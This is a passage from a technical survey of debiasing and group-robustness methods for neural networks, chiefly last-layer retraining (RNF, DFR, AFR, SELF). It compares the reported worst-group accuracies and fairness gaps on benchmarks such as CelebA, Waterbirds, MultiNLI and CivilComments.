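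On MEPS, random group labels produced over a third of the improvement in parity ratio. Du and colleagues attribute this to some random pairs still mixing the two groups. But in the three-coordinate linear example, pairs drawn at random within each label give exactly the skewed head, however strong the squared smoothing penalty is, because their midpoints and differences keep the same proportions of gender and noise as the original data. The gain on MEPS probably comes from something the linear example leaves out. Smoothing may make a non-linear head's predictions more alike for everybody, which would raise the parity ratio without any information about race.

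Du and colleagues also tested whether retraining only the last layer is enough. On CelebA, this raised the parity ratio from 0.836 to 0.966 and moved the equalized odds sum from −0.290 to −0.052, while accuracy fell from 0.668 to 0.641. Both accuracies are low for a yes/no question, and a head that gives nearly everyone the same answer will have a ratio near 1. On MEPS, retraining the last layer lowered accuracy by only 0.002. A single linear layer may do well here because it has fewer ways to treat an averaged representation differently from a real person's.

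The equalized odds figure is a signed sum, so the −0.052 on CelebA could come from two gaps of −0.026 or from gaps of −0.252 and +0.200.

To see whether the new head relied less on gender, Du and colleagues trained one linear model to predict gender from the Adult representations and another to imitate the head. The cosine similarity between the two models' weights, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, fell from 0.272 to 0.075 after retraining.

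The drop suggests that the head uses gender less, but it does not measure that use directly. A probe's weights are those that best predict gender from the representation, and they are not the same as d, the direction in which gender shifts the representation. In the three-coordinate example with balanced data, the gender probe has weights proportional to (0, 1, 2). The attribute-free head, (1, 0, −1), has a cosine similarity of −0.63 with that probe, not 0.

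### Reruns and follow-ups

In *Fairness via Adversarial Attribute Neighbourhood Robust Learning*, Qi, Ardeshir and colleagues (2022) reran RNF on the same three datasets as a baseline for their method, RAAN. RAAN trains on real representations instead of midpoints. It uses true group labels and gives more weight to people who closely resemble members of the other group with the same class label. It can retrain the head alone or the encoder as well. Qi and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy over five runs.

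| Worst-group accuracy | MEPS | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 32.8% | 54.0% | 40.7% |
| RNF | 31.9% | 58.9% | 50.2% |
| RAAN, head only | 33.1% | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| RAAN, encoder and head | 35.2% | 68.1% | 66.4% |

RNF helped on Adult and CelebA but not on MEPS, and even where it helped, the worst-off group's accuracy was still below 60 percent. Changing the encoder as well improved results far more than any change to the head alone. Qi and colleagues obtained these figures with Adam, a common training algorithm, and could not get a valid RNF result with plain stochastic gradient descent.

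The rerun may have understated the method. Qi and colleagues tried smoothing weights of at most 0.0004, but mndu suggests up to 0.035 for MEPS in the usage notes for the published code, *RNF-Fairness*. If the two implementations scale the losses alike, the rerun had almost no smoothing. In the three-coordinate example, where scores run from −1 to +1 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 0.035 corresponds to the 0.07 that raised accuracy in the disagreeing groups to 88.0 percent. A weight of 0.0004 would have left the head almost at (2, 1, 0).

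Gender also remains easy to predict from the internal features of models trained by interpolation. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect smiles in CelebA photographs, with nine times as many examples of one gender as of the other. They then debiased the networks with interpolation methods that follow Du and colleagues and an earlier mixing technique. The equalized odds gap fell from 21.7 to 5.6 points, but a classifier that guessed gender from the internal features was right 83.4 percent of the time before debiasing and 82.9 percent after. That difference is within the run-to-run spread. They do not specify whether the encoder stayed frozen. If it did, the features could not have changed.

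The prediction scores revealed less. An attacker with only the debiased model's score guessed gender no better than chance, but one with the scores of both the biased and the debiased model was right 75.2 percent of the time. The three-coordinate example shows why. The two heads are u − c·d with different values of c, so an attacker can use two scores for the same person to calculate u·z and d·z, which together hold everything the representation contains about gender. A company that replaces a biased model with a debiased one therefore exposes this information to anyone who saved the old predictions.

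Du and colleagues suggested that experts could label the group of a small share of people to improve the proxy labels. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias with Limited Annotations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) also used a small labelled share, but trained on the true group labels directly. They freeze the lower layers and retrain the head with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average scores. They square this difference separately for each true class label, so opposite gaps cannot cancel in training. Their evaluation on Adult and CelebA still uses the signed sum of the gaps, so they can cancel there.

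In the three-coordinate example, this penalty is proportional to (w·d)², with no noise term because the noise averages out within each group. A strong penalty therefore leads to the attribute-free head, which has 92.1 percent accuracy in every group. Smoothing between individual pairs cannot reach this head.

The algorithm chooses whom to label one person at a time. It finds the group where the model does worst, relative to the average for that label, and picks the person in that group whose representation is farthest from those already labelled. With labels for less than 3 percent of the data, Wang and colleagues reduced bias about as much as a method that used all the group labels, and more than a method that relied on proxy labels from generalized cross entropy. Labelling people at random did almost the worst of the methods they compared, because a random sample has the same skew as the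 data.

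## Retraining the head on group-balanced data: Deep Feature Reweighting

Besides defining a penalty, group labels can be used to select examples among which the attribute no longer predicts the label. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) fits the head to such examples. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the standard way, discard its head and fit a new one to held-out examples, with the same number from every group. With unlimited data and least squares, this would give the balanced head of the three-coordinate example. In real datasets, the smallest group may have only one or two hundred held-out examples, and most of the method's details deal with that shortage.

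### The five steps

1. Train the whole network by standard training on the skewed data.
2. Freeze the encoder, discard the head and compute the representation of every example in a held-out set with known groups.
3. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on this subset, and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
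5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

The first step needs no group labels, but the others need them for the whole held-out set. DFR uses these labels to balance the groups and to tune its only setting, the strength of the penalty. It chooses the strength by worst-group accuracy on half of the held-out set, then refits on all of it. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all rival methods also need a group-labelled validation set for tuning, and argue that such data are better used to fit the model.

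Averaging makes up for some of the data that step 3 throws away. The rare group is the same in every draw, but the examples from the larger groups change. On photographs of celebrities, worst-group accuracy was 85 percent for a single fit and 88.6 percent for an average of three fits.

The data in step 2 must be new to the encoder. Standard training fits the encoder closely to the few training examples that break the shortcut, so a head refitted on them learns from representations that differ from those of new examples of the same kind. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, refitting on balanced training data raised worst-group accuracy only from 55.6 to 58.0 percent, while refitting on held-out data raised it to 70.1 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained an encoder without the rare groups and used those groups only to refit the head, which raised worst-group accuracy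 from 8.4 to 66.5 percent.

Discarding examples also worked better than drawing the rare groups more often, which reached 67.7 percent on held-out data from the celebrity photographs, against 88.3 percent for DFR. Welfert and colleagues proved that discarding and reweighting are equivalent with unlimited data, so the difference must come from finite samples or from the way the head trains. The comparison can't show which, because the versions also differed in their penalty and training algorithm.

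### An L1 penalty and a spread-out attribute

An L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. The fit then sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are more weights than examples. On the Waterbirds bird photographs, DFR fits 2,048 weights to about 500 images. Worst-group accuracy there was 92.9 percent with the penalty and 87.7 percent without it. On the celebrity photographs, it was 88.3 percent with the penalty and 86.0 percent without it.

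The result of retraining the head with an L1 penalty depends on how the encoder distributes information among its coordinates. Rotating the representation would change the predictions of this head, but not those of a head trained with a penalty on squared weights. The L1 penalty favours signals concentrated in a few coordinates, whereas cancelling an attribute spread across many may require weight on coordinates that hold no task signal.

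In the three-coordinate example, an L1 penalty lowers accuracy where income and gender disagree. Without a penalty, the balanced head has weights proportional to (5, 1, −3) and is 91.2 percent accurate there. When least squares is fit with an L1 penalty on standardized coordinates, the second weight reaches zero first as the penalty grows. The weights are then proportional to about (3.4, 0, −1), and accuracy is 89.3 percent. A stronger penalty also removes the third coordinate, which measures gender alone. That leaves (1, 0, 0), with 84.1 percent accuracy, barely better than the skewed head's 83.4 percent.

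This calculation assumes unlimited data, where a penalty can only do harm. With 500 examples, ignoring thousands of noisy coordinates evidently helped more than the penalty hurt. Averaging ten sparse heads also reduces the harm, since the average has a non-zero weight wherever any of the heads does.

### Evidence that the encoder had learned the task signal

Retraining the head can only help if the representation contains the task signal. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the background typical of the other class. They made versions of the dataset with a weaker and a stronger correlation between bird and background, trained a ResNet-50 on each, and tested the networks on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. They did not retrain the head in this experiment.

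| Training images in which the background fits the bird | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row never trained on a bird against the wrong background, and it did worse than guessing on such images. With the background removed, it was nearly as accurate as the network trained on balanced data. This happened because the head's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a misleading background outweighed a bird that the network could recognize. The pattern was the same for a network trained to name the background when the type of bird always matched it in training. That network scored 36.1 percent on ordinary images and 92.7 percent on backgrounds without birds.

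However, the bird signal may not have come from training on Waterbirds. All these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, DFR reached only 53.9 percent. An ImageNet encoder with no training on Waterbirds reached 88.7 percent with a new head. Most of the signal on this dataset therefore came from ImageNet. On the celebrity photographs, DFR reached 85.0 percent from random weights, while the ImageNet encoder with only a new head reached 73.1 percent. That dataset is far larger, and the encoder did learn the features it needed from training on the skewed task.

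The Dominoes images test the point without any pretraining. Each one stacks two small pictures. The top half shows the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST dataset. The bottom half, which determines the label and is harder to read, shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In the training data, the top digit matches the label in 95, 99 or 100 percent of images.

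When the digit in the top half matched the label perfectly, a ResNet-20 relied entirely on the digit, and its worst-group accuracy was zero. Blacking out the top half does not show whether such a network has learned anything about the bottom half, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0 and the network may treat an empty area as a 1. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore used a decoding test, which became the basis of DFR. They froze the encoder, fitted a logistic regression to its features on a group-balanced set, and measured worst-group accuracy on new images. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of images, the new head's worst-group accuracy was close to that of a network trained only on the bottom halves, for all three kinds of picture. With a perfect match, the new head still did well on the 7s and 9s and on the clothes, but not on the vehicles.

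A control experiment weakens the result for the perfect shortcut. A network trained only on the top halves, with its head then refitted on full images, scored 92.5 percent on the 7s and 9s, 92.1 percent on the clothes and 61.4 percent on the vehicles. The network trained on both halves was clearly better only on the 7s and 9s, at 99 percent. On clothes and vehicles it did about as well as the control, whose encoder had never trained on them, so the perfect shortcut seems to have left its encoder with little more than general-purpose image features.

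Because DFR leaves the representation unchanged, the new head's accuracy measures how much of the task signal a linear head can extract from it. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) uses DFR this way on encoders for graphs (networks of linked nodes). It freezes an encoder at six points in training, from epoch 10 to epoch 150, and refits the head on balanced data each time. Comparing each new head's accuracy with the original head's separates what the encoder has learned from how well the original head uses it.

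### Results on four benchmarks

DFR's main results come from four datasets. In Waterbirds, the rare groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from other colours, whereas Du and colleagues predicted wavy hair. Blond men make up 1 percent of the photographs and blond women 14 percent, so a network learns to treat male features as evidence against blond hair.

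The other two datasets are text. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are common in contradictions, which makes them a shortcut. Only 1,521 pairs contain such a word and have a second sentence that follows from the first. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not. The shortcut is whether a comment mentions one of eight identities, such as black, Christian or LGBT. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of identity and label.

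Kirichenko and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model, for text. Group DRO, the strongest competing method, trains the whole network with extra weight on whichever group is performing worst, and requires group labels for all the training data. Mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Mean, standard training | Mean, DFR |
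|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matched group DRO except on MultiNLI, where it was three points behind, and it needed far fewer group labels. Its largest gain in worst-group accuracy was 41 points, on CelebA, where mean accuracy fell by four points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much errors on blond men should count relative to errors on everyone else.

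Retraining the head also worked when the original classifier was poor. One Waterbirds network, trained with a stronger penalty on its weights, had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1 percent, and a new head raised it to 88.0 percent. On CelebA, retraining more of the network on the same balanced data lowered worst-group accuracy, from 88.3 percent with only the last layer retrained to 87.2 with the last two layers, 83.0 with the last block of layers and 77.8 with the entire network retrained from scratch. A few hundred balanced images are enough to fit a linear head but too few to train an encoder.

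Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe DFR as still the best-performing last-layer retraining method. They attribute the gains from retraining mainly to better group balance in the held-out set, and expect DFR's performance to be the upper limit for versions that work without group labels.

### Adding a fairness penalty

Group-balanced data do not guarantee equal error rates, as the balanced head in the three-coordinate example showed. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a penalty to the loss when refitting the head. The paper tests three penalties, each based on a different definition of fairness.

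The equalized odds penalty is α(FP + FN), where α sets its strength. Let p be the predicted probability of blond hair. FP is the absolute difference between a value for men and a value for women. The value for men is the sum of p over men who are not blond, divided by the number of men, and the value for women is calculated the same way. FN is the same calculation with 1 − p, over people who are blond. Using probabilities instead of yes/no predictions makes the penalty smooth, so training can reduce it, and taking the two absolute differences separately prevents them from cancelling.

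Accuracy equality requires the same overall accuracy for men and women. Its penalty is α times the absolute difference between their average losses. The requirement is weak because correct answers in one class can offset errors in the other. In the invented census table, the head classifies 92.2 percent of women and 84.0 percent of men correctly, so men are worse off by this measure, even though the head finds only 40 percent of the women with high incomes.

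The goal of max-min fairness is to raise worst-group accuracy. Training minimizes the largest of the four groups' average losses instead of adding a penalty.

The equalized odds penalty works as intended only on balanced data, because its formula divides by all the men rather than by the blond men. In a group-balanced set, half the men and half the women are blond, so this halves each rate. In CelebA's validation set, 2 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women are blond, so FN would be zero if the model missed blond men about twelve times as often as blond women.

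Before refitting any heads with penalties, Mao and colleagues checked the encoder with a test similar to the grey-background one. They cut the hair out of 29,300 CelebA photographs and placed it on grey. The original network, a ResNet-18 with standard training, had a worst-group accuracy of 26.8 percent on full photographs. With its last layer refitted to 428 balanced hair-only images, it reached 86.3 percent on the remaining ones. An encoder trained on balanced photographs reached 82.7 percent, so the skewed training had not damaged the signal for hair colour.

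The next table compares five ways to train. UTKFace contains 23,705 face photographs, and the task is to classify whether a person is 35 or younger, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences between genders in true positive rate and false positive rate. Each column uses its corresponding penalty, and Mao and colleagues' weighted accuracies are in brackets. All numbers are percentages on test data, averaged over twenty runs.

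| Dataset and method | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | | | |
| Whole network, penalty | 49.9 (91.4) | 4.9 (91.4) | 39.3 (91.0) |
| New head, skewed data | 32.7 (91.3) | 4.3 (91.3) | 59.8 (91.3) |
| New head, balanced data | 20.7 (90.8) | 2.0 (90.8) | 73.2 (90.8) |
| New head, skewed data, penalty | 15.3 (90.1) | 0.9 (90.4) | 71.7 (88.8) |
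| New head, balanced data, penalty | 10.7 (89.2) | 0.3 (90.0) | 80.3 (89.8) |
| **UTKFace** | | | |
| Whole network, penalty | 14.1 (80.4) | 3.7 (80.5) | 71.0 (81.4) |
| New head, skewed data | 15.2 (79.3) | 2.9 (79.3) | 68.9 (79.3) |
| New head, balanced data | 10.4 (79.7) | 2.6 (79.7) | 72.7 (79.7) |
| New head, skewed data, penalty | 14.0 (79.3) | 2.8 (79.1) | 72.6 (77.9) |
| New head, balanced data, penalty | 2.6 (78.1) | 1.1 (78.5) | 74.5 (78.8) |

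On both datasets, adding the equalized odds penalty when training on balanced data lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and reduced the gap by a further 8 to 10 points. The advantage over penalizing the whole network was large on CelebA and modest on UTKFace, where the smallest group is 13 percent of the training data, compared with 1 percent in CelebA.

The whole-network penalty failed on CelebA because the network was flexible enough to classify every training image correctly. This left no gap in training error rates between groups, so the penalty was zero and had no effect on training. The gap on test photographs was still 49.9 points. Mao and colleagues add, based on earlier experiments on faces and medical images, that a very flexible decision boundary can satisfy a fairness criterion on the training data without becoming fairer on other data.

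A new head on ResNet-18 has only about a thousand weights. It reached about 90 percent accuracy on its 6,276 balanced training images, so errors and gaps between groups remained for the penalty to act on.

Overfitting decreased but remained. The equalized odds gap of the best CelebA head was 3.1 points on its own training images and 10.7 on test images. One likely cause is that 1,387 of the 1,569 blond men in the balanced set came from the encoder's training data. Reusing such data also lowered DFR's accuracy in the DFR paper's own comparisons. In a transfer experiment consistent with this explanation, an encoder trained only on ImageNet gave a test gap of 6.2 points, although accuracy fell to 84.1 percent. Reusing the encoder's training data may also help explain why the best worst-group accuracy here, 80.3 percent, is below the 88.3 percent that DFR reached on the same hair task, though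 DFR also used a larger encoder, the L1 penalty and averaging.

The number of weights cannot be the whole explanation either. Mao and colleagues also unfroze one block of layers at a time, keeping the balanced data and the penalty. Retraining any block except the input layer avoided the problem, even though each of these blocks has many more weights than the last layer. Retraining the first block usually beat retraining the others. Balanced data and a network that has already learned the task may therefore matter as much as a small head. The table does not show how much each of these matters, because it has no row for a whole network with both a penalty and balanced data.

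### Signals the encoder never learned

Retraining the last layer is sufficient, as the title of the DFR paper claims, only if the encoder has learned the task signal. A perfect shortcut can prevent that. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023; not the Du behind representation neutralization) built a four-class version of the stacked images. Each image pairs a photograph of a car, truck, cat or dog with a handwritten digit. In the training data, one digit always accompanies cars and cats, and another always accompanies trucks and dogs. In the test data, the digits are independent of the photographs.

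The network was 49.2 percent accurate, as expected if it used the digit to narrow four classes down to two. Refitting the head on data without the shortcut raised accuracy to 68.1 percent, about halfway to the 87.8 percent reached by a network trained on the photographs alone. These are overall accuracies, and accuracy on the worst group may have been lower.

Even before retraining, the network could tell vehicles from animals 96.8 percent of the time, because the digit does not separate cars from cats and the encoder had to learn the difference. But the network could use the digit to tell cars from trucks without learning much about how they differ. Retraining the head only reweights the encoder's features, so it cannot recover a difference they do not capture.

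Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits shows that DFR loses more accuracy as the shortcut becomes more reliable in the training data. The shortcut was colour, with one colour for each of five classes of digits. When colour matched the class in 80 percent of training images, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 93.8 percent, close to the 94.5 percent of a network trained on data with no such link. It fell to 91.6 percent at a match of 95 percent, 80.4 at 99.5 and 77.3 at 100. Most of the signal survived even in the last two cases, where the original network had a worst-group accuracy of zero.

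A calculation in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) suggests why the damage comes so late. If one part of a network has learned the shortcut as well as possible, and the shortcut matches the label in a share λ of the examples, the gradient from which the rest of the network learns the task signal is 4λ(1 − λ) times its size without the shortcut. This factor is 0.36 at λ = 0.9, 0.04 at λ = 0.99 and zero at λ = 1, so learning slows as the shortcut gets more reliable but stops only when the match is perfect. In their simulations, with an unlimited supply of new examples, small networks learned the task signal completely even at λ = 0.99. Such slow learning is less likely to finish when data are limited, and the networks that took longest also did worse when examples were few.

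The shortcut stayed in the representation after the networks had learned the task signal, and when it was strongly linked to the label, it persisted through long training. In these networks, separate neurons carried the shortcut and the task signal, and refitting the head worked by lowering the weights on the shortcut's neurons. This is the easiest case for DFR. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, found that image networks mix the two signals within the same coordinates. On stacked images, they changed one half of the image at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. The half that decides the label accounted for 69.9 percent of the change after standard training, 81.6 percent after DFR and 95.6 percent in a network trained without the shortcut.

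Noise in the task signal can also keep an encoder from learning it, even when the shortcut is imperfect. Noise here means the share of examples in which a feature disagrees with the label, which in Waterbirds is 5 percent for the background and zero for the bird. Ye and colleagues study a two-layer linear network, where r is the signal's noise variance divided by the shortcut's. They prove that when r is below 1 and training has run long enough, the error after refitting the head is at most (1 + r) times the best possible error. With r = 0.1, it is within 10 percent of the best. When the signal is noisier than the shortcut, they prove a lower bound on the error that grows with r. The encoder then represents the signal only weakly, and a head that amplifies it also amplifies the shortcut's noise.

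They tested this by flipping labels in the training data and comparing two encoders, each with a new head: the original with ImageNet weights, and the same encoder after standard training on the task. On Dominoes, training the encoder raised accuracy by 6.7 points on average when the signal was less noisy than the shortcut, but lowered it by up to 12 points as the signal became noisier. On Waterbirds, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when the labels were correct and lowered it by 5.5 points when 10 percent were wrong. It was already harmful at 6 percent label noise, just above the background's 5 percent noise rate. This weakness doesn't show up on the standard benchmarks because their labels are mostly clean, while labels for income, illness or toxicity often are not.

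Freeze then Train changes how the encoder is trained. Without using the labels, it finds the directions along which the ImageNet representation varies most and freezes them. Standard training then fits the remaining features. With 10 percent of the Waterbirds labels wrong, worst-group accuracy after refitting the head rose from 87.6 to 92.4 percent. The freezing has to happen before training on the skewed labels, so the method cannot repair an encoder that has already lost the signal.

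## Retraining the head without group labels

DFR needs a group label for every held-out example, and often nobody has collected them. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tried retraining the head without these labels. They split the training data at random, trained the network on 95 percent of it and retrained the head on the other 5 percent. In both stages they sampled the classes equally often but did not balance the groups, so the head's data were as skewed as the encoder's. Worst-group accuracy was still higher than with class-balanced training on all the data, by up to 17 points, on three of the four benchmarks from the DFR paper. LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch" and could not explain it.

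### Balancing the classes

Class balancing needs only the task labels. In the invented census table, 700 people have high incomes and 2,300 have low ones, so balancing the classes multiplies everyone's predicted odds of a high income by 23/7, or about 3.3. The predicted probability rises from 63 to 85 percent for the man in that example and from 31 to 59 percent for the woman with the same profile, so both are now above the 50 percent cut-off.

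Class balancing multiplies the odds of high income by the same factor for men and women, so the gap in log odds between them, which group balancing would remove, stays the same. Class balancing corrects the predictions for many high-earning women by making a high-income prediction more likely for everyone, but gender remains as useful to the head as before.

On CelebA, class balancing raises the share of blond men from 0.9 to 2.9 percent, while group balancing would raise it to 25 percent. Class balancing does nothing on MultiNLI because its classes are already equal in size. LaBonte and colleagues compared the options on half of each benchmark's validation set. SELF, in the fourth row, is their method for choosing examples, which is described below.

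| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, classes balanced | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New head, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| New head, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF (early-stop disagreement) | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR, their version | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

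The CivilComments figures are higher than those in the DFR paper because LaBonte and colleagues merge the eight identities into one, which leaves four groups instead of 16. Waterbirds is also unusual because its validation set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class, so even the head retrained without balancing saw more balanced backgrounds than the encoder did. On the other three datasets, a head retrained without balancing did worse than the class-balanced network.

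LaBonte and colleagues found that the first quarter of the worst-group data brought 67 percent of the total improvement over standard training, averaged over the four datasets. They started from a group-balanced set and replaced most of the worst group with other examples of the same class. For CelebA, this cut blond men from 92 to 23 and raised blond women from 92 to 161.

### Weighting examples by how badly the first model did

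Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) also tries to correct the balance within each class. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network in the standard way on 80 percent of the training data. They then run it on the remaining 20 percent and record p, the probability it gives to each example's true class. Each example gets the weight

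β·exp(−γp),

where β is one divided by the number of examples in its class and γ sets how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted examples. They compute the weights once and refit the head on the weighted loss, with a penalty that keeps the new weights close to the old head's.

With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.9 gets the weight exp(−3.6), or 0.027. An example of the same class with p = 0.2 gets exp(−0.8), or 0.449, about 16 times as much. If 95 of every 100 examples in the class have p = 0.9 and the other 5 have p = 0.2, those 5 receive 46 percent of the class's total weight. With γ = 0, all examples in a class count equally and AFR reduces to class balancing.

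As in DFR, the head has to be refit on examples that the network was not trained on. Otherwise p would be close to 1 for nearly every example, regardless of group.

On Waterbirds, AFR with γ = 4.4 gave the four groups 23, 15, 31 and 31 percent of the total weight. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.4 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for standard training and 92.9 percent for DFR. On MultiNLI and CivilComments, AFR's worst-group accuracy was within two points of DFR's. On a chest X-ray task where the shortcut was which of two collections an image came from, AFR raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4 to 56.0 percent but lowered mean accuracy from 95.3 to 70.1 percent.

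CelebA was harder for AFR, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.0 percent, about six points below DFR. Most of the extra weight went to blond women, because they also had lower accuracy than people who were not blond and outnumbered blond men 14 to 1. Qiu and colleagues then trained a neural network to find the weights that would best balance the groups, given only the first model's predictions and the class labels. It could not balance them either, because any such rule must give the same weight to a blond man and a blond woman with the same predictions. When Qiu and colleagues used the true groups to set the weights, worst-group accuracy rose to 86 percent, so the shortfall came from the weights and not from the encoder.

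### Choosing examples by disagreement

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), from LaBonte and colleagues, trains the head on a small set of selected examples instead of weighting all of them. The best version overall compares the fully trained network with a copy saved earlier in training and selects the held-out examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. People then label the class of only these examples, sometimes as few as 20. Training starts from the head's old weights and balances the classes.

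Disagreement between an early network and the finished one tends to pick out the worst group, because the early network mostly follows the simple pattern and the finished one has also fitted some exceptions. Selecting examples this way can work whichever network relies more on the shortcut. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early network did better on the worst group. Methods that treat the early network's mistakes as a sign of minority membership assume that it does worse on that group. Selecting examples by the early network's errors gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.8 percent on this dataset, while selecting by disagreement gave 79.1 percent.

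It is less clear how much the selection contributes. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples reached 80.5 percent on CivilComments, better than any of the selection rules, and 80.2 percent on CelebA, although the latter varied by 6.4 points between runs. Selecting misclassified examples can also produce a set that no linear head can fit. On MultiNLI, accuracy on those examples was as low as zero even after fine-tuning on them.

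### An explanation that failed and one that held up

Hill, LaBonte, Muthukumar and colleagues tried to explain the free lunch. Their first idea combined two known effects. The first is neural collapse, in which the representations of a class's training examples shrink towards the class average late in training. In skewed data, that average mostly reflects the majority group, so a head fitted to collapsed representations would be biased. Held-out examples would not have collapsed. The second effect is that logistic regression, trained by gradient descent without a penalty, slowly approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples. Under some conditions this boundary also has the best worst-group accuracy.

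Neither effect appeared in the experiments. Hill and colleagues measured collapse as the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between class averages, which falls to zero when collapse is complete. Even after more than three times the usual amount of training, this ratio was far from zero on all four benchmarks, and its values on training and held-out data differed by less than a factor of ten.

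For images, this test measured 100,352 numbers per example (49 image positions times 2,048 channels), but the head of a ResNet-50 receives only the 2,048 averages over those positions. The averages could collapse while the values at separate positions still varied, so the test could miss the collapse.

In a more direct test of the margin, the smallest margin in each group correlated only weakly with that group's test accuracy, with coefficients between −0.14 and 0.53. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained head had still not reached the largest-margin boundary.

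They then tested whether the gain came from better-balanced data. They set the ratio of minority to majority examples to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the encoder's training data and for the held-out set. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage fixed. To keep the comparison fair, the networks with standard training also received the held-out examples.

Retraining the head clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when the held-out set was worse balanced. A head retrained at a given ratio scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio. Worst-group accuracies under standard training and head retraining had an average correlation of 0.93 on Waterbirds and 0.997 on CivilComments, but only 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. A high correlation means only that the two accuracies rise and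 fall together, so the stronger evidence is that the gain appeared and disappeared as the balance changed. The same pattern held on Waterbirds and CelebA with a Swin Transformer, a different type of image network.

At the benchmarks' natural ratios too, a new head fitted to equally skewed data without class balancing was no better than standard training on any of the four datasets. Most of the reported gain therefore came from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by sampling the rare class more often, which lowers worst-group accuracy when a whole network is trained that way on CelebA or CivilComments. Refitting a linear head on fixed representations avoids this problem, so the new head recovered the accuracy the baseline had lost. Hill and colleagues attribute the gain on Waterbirds to its better-balanced validation set, but that does not explain the gain LaBonte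 and colleagues also reported there from splitting the training data alone.

In three combinations of balancing methods, on CelebA and CivilComments, the retrained head beat every whole-network result by at least one standard deviation. These results remain unexplained, though Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter.

On MultiNLI, by contrast, the retrained head's worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, on which the best results come from a mix with more majority than minority examples.

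### Equal weights are not always best

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide the evidence on MultiNLI in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*. They reweight every held-out example so that the refitted head does as well as possible on the worst groups of a small, group-labelled target set. In each round, they refit the head, estimate how slightly increasing each example's weight would change the loss on the target set, and update the weights.

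Minority groups gained weight on all four benchmarks, but the best heads did not give each group the same total weight, and examples within a group received very different weights. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 78.5 percent, almost four points above DFR's. On the other datasets the method roughly matched DFR, from 1.3 points below it on CelebA to 1.6 above it on CivilComments. Equal group sizes therefore lowered worst-group accuracy the most on MultiNLI, the dataset where Hill and colleagues found the exception.

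One reason is that heavy weights on a few examples make the fit depend on the accidents of those examples. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, work this out for a linear regression in which two groups differ only in their intercept. Let s be a group's share of the data and t its share in the population of interest. The best total weight for the group is then approximately

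(t + ηs)/(1 + η), with η = σ²(k + 1)/(n·D²·s(1 − s)),

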